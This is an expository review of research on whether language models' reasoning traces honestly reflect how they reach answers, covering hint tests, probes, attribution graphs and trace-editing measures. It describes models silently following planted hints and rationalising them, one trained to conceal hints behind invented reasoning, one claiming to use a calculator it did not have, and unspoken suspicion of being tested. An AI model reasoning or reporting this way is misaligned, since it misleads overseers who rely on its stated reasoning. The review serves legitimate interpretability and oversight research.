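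The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the brain-based version of that theory, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the findings suggest language models have an analogue of such a workspace. The Anthropic team takes no position on whether models have experiences, and the question of how reasoning and answers are connected does not depend on whether they do.

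In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, Hoel (2026) calls the approach unfalsifiable as a way to track consciousness. According to the summary of the essay in *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel also objects that the team dropped most requirements for a workspace except those that go along with being reportable, and that the older logit lens already reveals much of the same structure.

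The objection about reportability partly applies here too. The lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says, so we would expect changing them to change its reports. This selection may also help explain why lens directions generally have larger effects than others. But it doesn't explain why replacing "spider" with "ant" makes the model say "6" instead of "ant", which requires later layers to use the new animal to find a different number. If a simpler lens finds similar structure, the Jacobian lens is less novel, but its findings are less likely to be a quirk of one method.

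*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the lens detects something significant, but warns that explanations made after seeing the results are easy to overinterpret. In the published set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, reproduces some of the findings on an open model. Anthropic has released code for the method, so other researchers can run it on models whose traces they can edit freely.

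### Features, lens directions and neurons

An SAE's features depend partly on its training. Wang and colleagues repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B with an SAE that had four times as many features, and with a sparser one. The effects of removing the shared features on individual questions stayed similar, with average correlations of at least 0.80. The overlap scores were less stable. For Qwen3-1.7B, Jaccard scores from two SAEs correlated at only 0.41 to 0.67, depending on the task. A figure such as "60% of the features are shared" therefore depends partly on the SAE used.

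Counting the model's own neurons would avoid this problem, because they need no separate training. If many neurons proved to have one clear meaning each, SAEs would no longer be the obvious default. Repeating Wang and colleagues' comparison on neurons would then be an easy way to check which results depend on the dictionary. It would not solve the problem with reading both answers just before the model writes them, since a neuron can prepare the output as easily as an SAE feature can.

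Measurements by Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a concept such as "spider" may reach later layers through the combined output of many neurons, even if each of those neurons has a clear meaning of its own. They measured how strongly each MLP block amplifies different directions in the hidden state. In the middle layers, the blocks amplified lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, but they amplified the directions written by single neurons no more than random ones. They also strongly amplified SAE features that lined up closely with lens directions. Part of this advantage may come from the method itself, because the lens is designed to find directions with large effects on later layers.

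## Influences on the answer that the reasoning leaves out

A model's answer can depend on something that is absent from its reasoning trace. Researchers study such influences by introducing one themselves, so that they know what a complete trace should include.

### The hint test

The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that points to one of the options. If the answer moves to the hinted option, the experimenter checks whether the trace admits why:

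disclosure rate = traces that acknowledge the hint / answers that moved to the hinted option

Suppose a model answers 19 to the pens problem, but 23 when the prompt also includes a professor's belief that the answer is 23. If the reasoning trace reaches 23 through a calculation error and doesn't mention the professor, the disclosure rate falls.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. For one of their hints, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the letter was wrong. Barez and colleagues recount that the models argued at length for the wrong option without mentioning the pattern.

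Those models reasoned only because a prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran the test on models trained to reason, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that didn't disclose the hint tended to be longer than those that did, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omission. A model trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward disclosed them less than 2% of the time.

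### Why disclosure rates differ so much

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models and reported much higher rates of acknowledgment. It used the same six kinds of hint but made them more explicit. The five kinds given in words changed 10,276 answers. Traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, and the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size accounted for only about 7% of the variation.

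Young also used a second classifier, which searched for telltale phrases and passed the remaining traces to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Answers moved | Disclosed (Sonnet) | Disclosed (phrases, then panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
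| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows how much the rate depends on what counts as disclosure. The phrase search accepted any remark such as "the professor believes", whereas Sonnet judged whether the reasoning relied on that belief. A trace that includes the professor's view and a stated plan to solve the problem independently, but then reaches the professor's answer, passes the phrase search and may well fail with Sonnet. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

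Some answers may also have changed by chance. Young's sixth hint only put the target option first, without adding any text, and it changed 186 of 5,976 answers. If that many would have changed by chance under any hint, they would make up 29% of the cases in the table's first row but only 6% of those in the last. The traces for those answers would have had no hint influence to disclose, and leaving them out would raise the first row's rate from 35.5% to about 50% and the last row's from 79.4% to about 84%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

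Most studies put the hint in the user's message, but *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that disclosure also depends on where and how the hint is delivered. A single percentage therefore can't describe how open a model is about its influences.

Young also searched for words related to the hint in the traces and in the answers that users see. These words appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but an answer is usually a short summary, and a model has little reason to repeat all its reasoning in it. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will rarely learn about the hint.

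### Hints that take some working out

A model can, in a single forward pass, adopt a hint that names an option. If using the hint requires a long enough calculation, the model has to write the calculation down, where a reader can see it. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and supported it with tests on Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, extended the tests to eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

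One of their harder hints gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its position in the alphabet, counting A as 0. That makes 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and so points to option C. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, and for each model the team kept only questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. They then measured silent hint-following above chance:

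excess = share that followed the hint without acknowledging it − share that chose the same option with no hint

With simple hints, the excess ranged from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With hard hints, it was close to zero for most models and highest for Qwen3.5-122B, at 0.17.

This fits the argument, but a model may also ignore a hint because decoding it takes too much effort, and Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Their standard of disclosure also changed, since the trace had to refer to the supplied answer for a simple hint but only had to show the calculation for a hard one.

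Another result from Dhoot and colleagues suggests that necessity doesn't fully explain why models write out their use of hints. Most of the models could decode a small logic puzzle without a trace, so they could have followed that hint without writing it out. Yet for every combination of model and hint type, models followed hints silently at most 30% of the time. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made writing things out a habit, which later training could undo.

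OLMo-3, a model with public checkpoints, was also tested after three stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, it followed simple hints 19% of the time, and its traces failed to acknowledge them in 43% of those cases, after correction for chance. After training on preferences between pairs of responses, it followed fewer hints (15%) but left a larger share of them unacknowledged (57%). After reinforcement learning, it followed 10% of hints and left 51% of those unacknowledged.

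At the last stage, 76% of the "unacknowledged" traces, those that did not credit the hint, still mentioned the metadata in which the experimenters had planted it. Many of them focused on a neighbouring entry, a "success rate" of 73%, and included conclusions based on it.

### Three calculations traced inside one model

The hint test shows that a hint changed the answer, but not how. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to trace some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

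To make a graph, the researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the model's MLP blocks. It approximates the blocks' output with 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They ran a prompt through this stand-in, kept the original model's attention patterns fixed and added a correction wherever the stand-in differed from the original. This let them calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. Finally, they discarded the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

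For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones in the real model made it answer "Sacramento".

Three of their graphs concern arithmetic in reasoning traces:

- Asked for the square root of 0.64, the model got its 8 by taking the square root of 64, as its trace indicated.
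- Asked for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contains no sign of a calculation, so the number was probably a guess.
- Asked for a result that required multiplying the same cosine by 5, and told that the user had got 4 by hand, it worked backwards. The 4 from the hint and the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and the model wrote down 0.8 as the cosine.

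The last case is the trigonometry example that Barez and colleagues use. The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so the model could in principle have reached 0.8 by making a decent estimate, but two checks make this unlikely. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 in the real model moved its output away from 0.8. When the user suggested a different answer, the trace consistently ended at that answer, whereas in the square-root problem the model kept getting 8, with some second-guessing.

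This graph explains the 0.8 in the trace, but not whether the final 4 came from multiplying 0.8 by 5 or directly from the hint. The answer may well have depended on the trace, but the trace would still mislead a reader because it presents 0.8 as a computed cosine.

The guessing case is weaker evidence because it rests on not finding a calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues say they can't rule out one that their method missed. The method also takes attention as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published selected successes, and for the arithmetic cases they already had a good idea of what they would find. The graphs therefore show that a model can work backwards from a hint, but not how often it does.

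### Probes for motivated reasoning

Probes can cover far more examples. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 4B on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They asked each question without a hint, then once for every option with a hint towards that option. This gave them three main kinds of response:

| Response | Answer without hint | Answer with hint |
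|---|---|---|
| Motivated | another option | hinted option |
| Resistant | another option | unchanged |
| Aligned | hinted option | hinted option |

Motivated and aligned responses end in the same answer, and their reasoning traces may look the same. For hints from experts or metadata, the researchers removed every trace containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata" to test whether the hint's influence could still be detected from the hidden states.

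Before the trace began, their probes predicted which cases would become motivated, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82 depending on the model, benchmark and hint. These early probes separated motivated from aligned cases about as well as GPT-5-nano did as a monitor reading the whole trace. Probes at the end of the trace outperformed the monitor, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

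The early result could occur even if the model hasn't planned a rationalisation. A hint towards the option that the model already favours will produce an aligned response, so a probe could succeed by comparing the hinted option with the favoured one. The probe could also succeed by detecting the model's uncertainty, since hints probably sway the model most on questions that are hard for it. Every question appears with a hint towards each option, so the researchers could test the uncertainty explanation by comparing only cases that share a question.

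As in Boppana and colleagues' study, the comparison with the monitor was also uneven, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples while GPT-5-nano had only a prompt.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also tried to read the hinted option itself from the hidden states along the trace. In one of Qwen's middle layers, on general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, a probe identified the option 99% of the time at the start of the trace and 95% at the end, but in the middle its accuracy fell close to chance (25%). They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. At the end of the trace, the probe could identify the hinted option even when the model had rejected it, so it wasn't simply detecting the answer the model was about to give. This also means that finding the option in the hidden states doesn't show that the hint had any effect. Mirtaheri and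 Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on play any causal role.

### A model trained to use hints silently

In most of these experiments, nobody knows in advance whether the model has a mechanism for concealing hints. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar deliberately created a model that conceals them, using reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice prompts while inventing plausible reasoning. The trained model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, and its traces never mentioned a hint.

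To find what had changed, they applied transcoders trained on the original Gemma to the new model. Where the transcoders failed to reproduce the new model's hidden states, training had presumably added some computation. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features that had never been active in the original model were active on every prompt they tested.

Singhal and Kumar call these two features candidate parts of a hiding circuit. They found almost the same pattern of failures for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971, and they regard this as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of content. But training also changed the format of the model's responses, which could produce the same pattern for both kinds of hint. They estimate that the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change, and the transcoders couldn't separate that signal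 from the change in format. A more direct test would be to remove the two features and check whether the model starts to mention its hints or stops using them.

### Turning hidden states into text

Probes and hint tests need a suspected influence to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that doesn't. They train two copies of a model together. One receives a hidden state and writes a short description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding:

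variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt states / average squared distance of the states from their mean)

A score of 0 means the description was no more useful than always guessing the average state, and 1 means a perfect match. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, where the model never voiced a suspicion. The figure was below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

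These percentages depend on how the team counted. The team described the hidden states at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. If each description independently had only a 0.6% chance of referring to a test, 26% of responses would still count. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model's hidden states referred to a test for a quarter of its work. The count also includes descriptions that merely identify the benchmark, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", and recognising a well-known benchmark is a weaker state than believing that someone is watching.

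Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. Signs of test awareness became more common when the team steered the model towards the idea of being tested, and less common when they steered it away. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate of these signs or left it unchanged on all eleven tests. But on a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the method detected less awareness than the model openly expressed.

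The descriptions can be wrong. For a couplet about a carrot, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Readers can easily catch invented details like this by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model suspects that way. The copy that writes the descriptions is a full language model, so it may infer things that the hidden state doesn't contain. It also started from summaries by another Claude model, whose prompt had asked what a language model must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting broad themes that recur across tokens and confirming them by other means.

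In one case they did this with an attribution graph. Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The graph showed both results feeding into the final answer, with the larger, unreported influence coming from the model's own early answer.

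Showing that the content of a description affected the output requires an intervention, even when the description is accurate. In another experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team took the description of a single token in the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and rebuilt the hidden state from both versions. Adding the difference to the model's state at that token produced odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. This is good evidence that the reward influenced the answer, but the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

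They ran no such test on the coding benchmark, so nobody knows whether suspecting a test changed the code that the model wrote there.

### When leaving something out is misleading

A trace that omits a hint could be a false account of the answer or just an abridged one. Zaman and Srivastava think that the hint test confuses the two. In their own tests on three small models, at least 80% of the answers that moved had traces that didn't acknowledge the hint. They then sampled each response many times and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention it:

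faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of samples whose answer changed, *c* is the number of those that mention the hint, and C is the number of ways to choose *k* samples. For a professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B scored close to 0.9 with 16 traces. For hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, the small models' scores hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that traces that don't mention the professor are often just incomplete.

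The formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If 4 of 32 traces mention the hint, the score is 0.125 for one trace and 0.70 for eight, only because more traces give more chances for a mention. A rising score shows that the model sometimes mentions the hint, but not what the traces that don't mention it left out or why. The judge used to detect mentions was also poor, with 36% precision and 31% recall, though some other results held up when the analysis was limited to traces with none of the hint's words.

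Their mediation tests are more useful. They gave the model the hint with a trace it had written without the hint, and separately gave it a trace written with the hint, but with the hint itself removed. Metadata hints mostly changed the answer directly, with little contribution from the trace. Black squares mostly changed it through the trace, even when the trace never mentioned them. Such a trace is a partial record of what happened, because it includes the argument that changed the answer but leaves out the hint that shaped the argument.

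Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish a trace that rationalises a hinted answer, which they call "actively misleading", from one that hides a shortcut, which they call "lossy, not false". In their example of a shortcut, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by looking up a memorised pattern for numbers of about that size, but then describes the usual method of carrying digits. If the model never carried a digit, "lossy" is too generous, because the description is untrue.

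The distinction works better when applied to the statements in a trace than to the type of influence. A trace is false if it describes using a calculator when the model used none, or if it presents 0.8 as a calculated cosine when the model chose the number to fit the hint. A trace that gives sound reasons for option B but doesn't mention the professor contains no false statement, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) classes this kind of omission as a failure of completeness. The omission can still lead readers to think that the model would have chosen B anyway, which the hint test shows is wrong. This may not matter much to someone checking whether the reasons are good, but someone who wants to know whether another person influenced the model needs the missing detail.

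## Measuring whether stated reasoning and final answer agree

Most tests of a reasoning trace don't look inside the model. Researchers read the trace, edit it or rerun the model from some point in it, and they often call the result "faithfulness" whichever of these they did. Their tests measure at least four different properties:

- agreement: the final answer matches the conclusion of the trace
- dependence: the answer changes when someone changes the trace
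- validity: the trace correctly derives the answer from the question
- judged importance: the steps that readers consider important are the ones that moved the model towards its answer

Suppose a model solves the pens problem by writing "4 × 6 = 26, and 26 − 5 = 19", and then answers 19. The trace agrees with the answer because both give 19. If an experimenter changes the last number in the trace to 18 and the model then answers 18, the answer also depends on the trace. But the trace is not a valid derivation, because both equations are wrong and their errors cancel.

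Suppose the model reaches 19 in 95% of reruns, whether it restarts just before the multiplication or just after it. Writing that step then doesn't change how often the model reaches 19. A reader would probably still pick the multiplication as the key step, and that judgement would fail the fourth test.

### Agreement within one response

Agreement is the easiest property to check because it requires only a stored transcript, and the checker doesn't need to know the right answer. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for inconsistencies in transcripts from AI safety evaluations and sort them into six categories. The last column shows how often Claude chose the right category in a test set of 60 labelled transcripts, including real transcripts that Santano had edited to introduce a fault.

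| Category | Fault | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text doesn't engage with the question | 80% |
| Contradictory reasoning | The trace argues for incompatible conclusions | 0% |
| Apparent confusion | The trace is incoherent and leads nowhere | 50% |
| Reasoning reversal | The trace ends at one conclusion and the answer gives another | 75% |
| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores considerations that the trace raised | 62% |
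| Perfunctory reasoning | The trace is too thin to have produced the answer | 83% |

These percentages are rough because each category has only a handful of examples. The categories also cover more than disagreement. In a reversal or an abandonment, the answer departs from the trace, but most of the other categories are faults in the trace itself.

The scanner flagged between 0% and 26% of transcripts, depending on the model and the evaluation. On open-ended moral questions, it flagged about 1% of transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% from GPT-OSS 120B. In another evaluation, the models read a text and answered a multiple-choice question about which stage of their development it probably came from. The scanner flagged 15% of DeepSeek's transcripts, 26% of Gemini's and 7% of GPT-OSS's in that evaluation.

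Most of the flagged transcripts across the study had absent or perfunctory reasoning, so Gemini's 26% is not the rate at which it contradicted itself. Gemini's developer releases only a summary of its traces, so "too thin" may describe the summary rather than the full trace. One flagged DeepSeek transcript had no trace. There were also some real reversals, including one where Gemini's summary ended with the view that a piece of build code probably came from an evaluation, but the model answered "pretraining".

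Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, used a narrower definition to study models that answer questions about images. They trained four Qwen models by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. GPT-5 then extracted the conclusion of each trace and compared it with the final answer:

inconsistency rate = inconsistent responses / responses with an extractable trace and answer

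A trace that reached no definite conclusion counted as inconsistent. Inconsistency rates ranged from 8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a visual perception test to 100% for the much smaller Qwen2-VL-2B on visual puzzles. The latter suggests that the small model's puzzle traces almost never contained a definite answer.

In one example, the model had to decide whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. It concluded in its trace that the trailer was closer, but then answered "traffic cone". That answer was correct, so a response like this earns the full reward.

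On the puzzles, 12.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses combined a correct answer with an inconsistent trace, and 3.6% combined a wrong answer with one. About 78% of the inconsistent responses were therefore correct, compared with 75% of the consistent ones. If the model had been taking its answers from its traces, its inconsistent responses should have been wrong more often than its consistent ones. On competition maths with images, the paper reports two inconsistency rates for the same model, 15.8% and 60.7%. The lower figure may exclude responses from which GPT-5 could extract nothing.

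Cao and colleagues then added a reward for agreement, scored by a small classifier. The inconsistency rate fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the puzzles, it fell from 16.3% to 3.4%. Accuracy usually rose slightly.

However, a model can earn this reward by changing the trace to fit the answer, without reasoning any better. In the traffic cone example, before the extra training, the model wrote that the cone looked smaller than the trailer and gave this as a sign that it was farther away. Afterwards, it again wrote that the cone looked smaller, but gave the cone's size and position as signs that it was closer, so the trace now agreed with the answer.

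Even without such training, a scanner can't tell whether the answer came from the trace or both came from an early internal guess.

### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

A response can be internally consistent and still conflict with the model's response to a related question. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) used 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". Exactly one question in each pair has the answer "yes".

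Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered "no". It answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

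The team sampled ten responses to each question and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. On all questions of that type, its answers leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
3. The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, with 13.49% of pairs flagged. The rate was 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Rates in earlier versions of the study ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, but they fell when the team removed ambiguous questions.

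Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models lean towards an answer and then justify it. But the order of the names might also change which facts a model recalls. In 52% of the typical model's flagged pairs, the argument stayed the same but the facts changed, such as the release date of a film. Differences in recall could explain many of these pairs. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but argued differently, as a biased model would. These pairs are stronger evidence of bias, but they are a small part of an already small number of flagged pairs.

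### Changing the trace

To test whether a model's final answer depends on its stated reasoning, an experimenter has to change the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four such tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, and researchers still use variants of them. The model answered questions from eight multiple-choice benchmarks, usually with traces of three to six sentences.

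- For truncation, they cut the trace after each sentence and made the model answer.
- To add a mistake, they had another model write a faulty version of one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
- For paraphrasing, they had a model that couldn't see the question reword the start of the trace, and the original model again continued from there.
- For filler, they replaced the whole trace with dots.

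Paraphrasing barely affected accuracy, so the exact wording probably did not carry hidden information that the model needed. Filler did not improve accuracy over answering directly. Results of the other two tests varied widely between benchmarks. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the team cut or edited the trace.

| Benchmark | Accuracy gain from trace (points) | Truncation | Added mistake |
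|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers can depend on its trace even when the trace barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, traces raised accuracy by only one point, but changing them altered more answers than on any other benchmark except AQuA. Presumably, the traces corrected some answers and made about as many others wrong.

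An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. After a mistake was added, the model wrote the rest of the trace itself, so it could have corrected the mistake and reached the same answer even though it relied on the trace. Up to a fifth of the edits may also not have been plausible mistakes.

Lanham and colleagues also compared model sizes by measuring how often a model's answer with a reasoning trace differed from its answer without one. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model. They describe the larger model's reasoning as less faithful. A more cautious reading is that the larger model depended less on its trace, since it could often reach the same answer without one. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that a trace written after the model has settled on an answer could still describe its reasoning correctly.

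### Which traces to count

Even a well-designed intervention can give two different results, depending on which traces the experimenter counts. Suppose someone edits 100 traces and checks whether the model's answer follows the edit. These numbers are made up:

| Original answer | Traces | Answers that follow the edit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Wrong | 40 | 12 | 30% |
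| All | 100 | 66 | 66% |

An experimenter who keeps only the correct traces reports 90%, while one who keeps them all reports 66%. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for the difference. Let *A* be 1 if the answer follows the edit and 0 if it doesn't, and let *C* be 1 if the original answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Then

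gap = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1)

Cov is the covariance, the average of *A* × *C* minus the product of their averages. In the example, it is 0.54 − 0.66 × 0.60 = 0.144. Dividing by 0.60 gives 0.24, the 24-point gap between 90% and 66%. The gap disappears only if following the edit is unrelated to being correct, or if every answer is correct.

Pan and Pan measured the gap between stated reasoning and final answer on arithmetic problems made of linked steps. They changed one intermediate value and used a program to compute the new correct answer.

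| Model | All problems | Only those first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 55.5% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 52.7% | 58.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 50.7% | 58.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.0% | 45.6% |

The gap was clearest for GLM-5.3, at 7.4 points over 1,000 problems. For DeepSeek-v4-pro and GLM-5.2, it was small enough to be due to chance. Selection can also change a ranking. DeepSeek-v4-pro ranked first when all problems were counted and third when only the correct ones were, although the top three were then within a point of one another.

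Part of the gap arises because easier problems are more likely to be selected. For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations per problem accounted for 43% of the gap. This complicates comparisons between models, because a weak model's correct answers come mostly from easy problems, while a strong model's come from a wider range.

The size of these gaps may be different in other tests. Pan and Pan gave the edited problem to the model as a separate task, so a model had to be good at arithmetic to "follow the edit". A model that is good at arithmetic is also more likely to get the original answer right, which alone would produce a gap. The formula, however, holds for any test.

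In a review of 18 papers, Pan and Pan found several ways of selecting which answers to count. The hint test, for example, counts only answers that changed to the hinted option. This is legitimate if the researcher wants to know about that group, but it is misleading to report a rate for correct answers as the rate for all of the model's answers.

### Whether the trace is a valid derivation

Programs can't check most natural-language traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses iGSM, a set of artificial school maths problems for which a program can determine which quantities each step needs. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, and asks for the total number of organs. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 equals 16 instead of 39.

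The checker accepts a trace if it defines every quantity before using it, uses the right inputs at each step, makes no arithmetic errors and ends with the quantity in the question. The team trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch, using only valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations, and then gave it longer problems.

| Operations | Correct answers (out of 4,096) | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
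|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

A correct answer was therefore much weaker evidence of a valid trace on problems harder than those in training. At 23 operations, 384 of the 750 invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic. Their only fault was that they did not match the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

Not all of the 31.6% reflects bad reasoning. Nearly half of the invalid traces at that length had formatting that the checker couldn't parse. The checker also rejects a step that uses a different quantity with the same value, even if the problem states that the two are equal. Some of the other traces may have reached the right answer by luck, since always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

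The team also trained models on deliberately damaged traces, to see whether an invalid trace could still be useful:

| Traces used in training | Accuracy, 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From unrelated problems | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
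| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The models trained on scrambled traces learned to write a scrambled opening followed by normal steps. None of their traces passed the checker, but with 30% of sentences scrambled, the model still did far better on 15-operation problems than a model without traces. The scrambled part contained the right names and numbers, and the later steps were intact, so an invalid trace can evidently still help a model solve a problem.

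By contrast, the model trained on traces from unrelated problems answered 82% correctly, averaged over all problems of up to 15 operations, although every trace it wrote belonged to some other problem. A model trained without traces did slightly better, at 88%. The first model therefore probably worked out its correct answers from the question, without using the trace.

A trace without unnecessary steps may also reflect the training data rather than planning. The iGSM paper reported that its models computed only the quantities a question needed, and interpreted this as evidence that they planned ahead, but the training traces had the same property. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems contained no unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

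These models are tiny and were trained on only one kind of problem, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial models. But larger models do sometimes write invalid derivations of correct answers. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a competition problem in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every *n* for which 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive integers. The model found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried one combination for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every larger *n*. The answer was correct and agreed with the trace, but the trace contained no such examination.

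### Judging which steps matter

Readers often want to know which part of a trace led to the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured this by rerunning the model 50 times from each point in its trace:

importance of a step = P(same final answer, restarting after the step) − P(same final answer, restarting before it)

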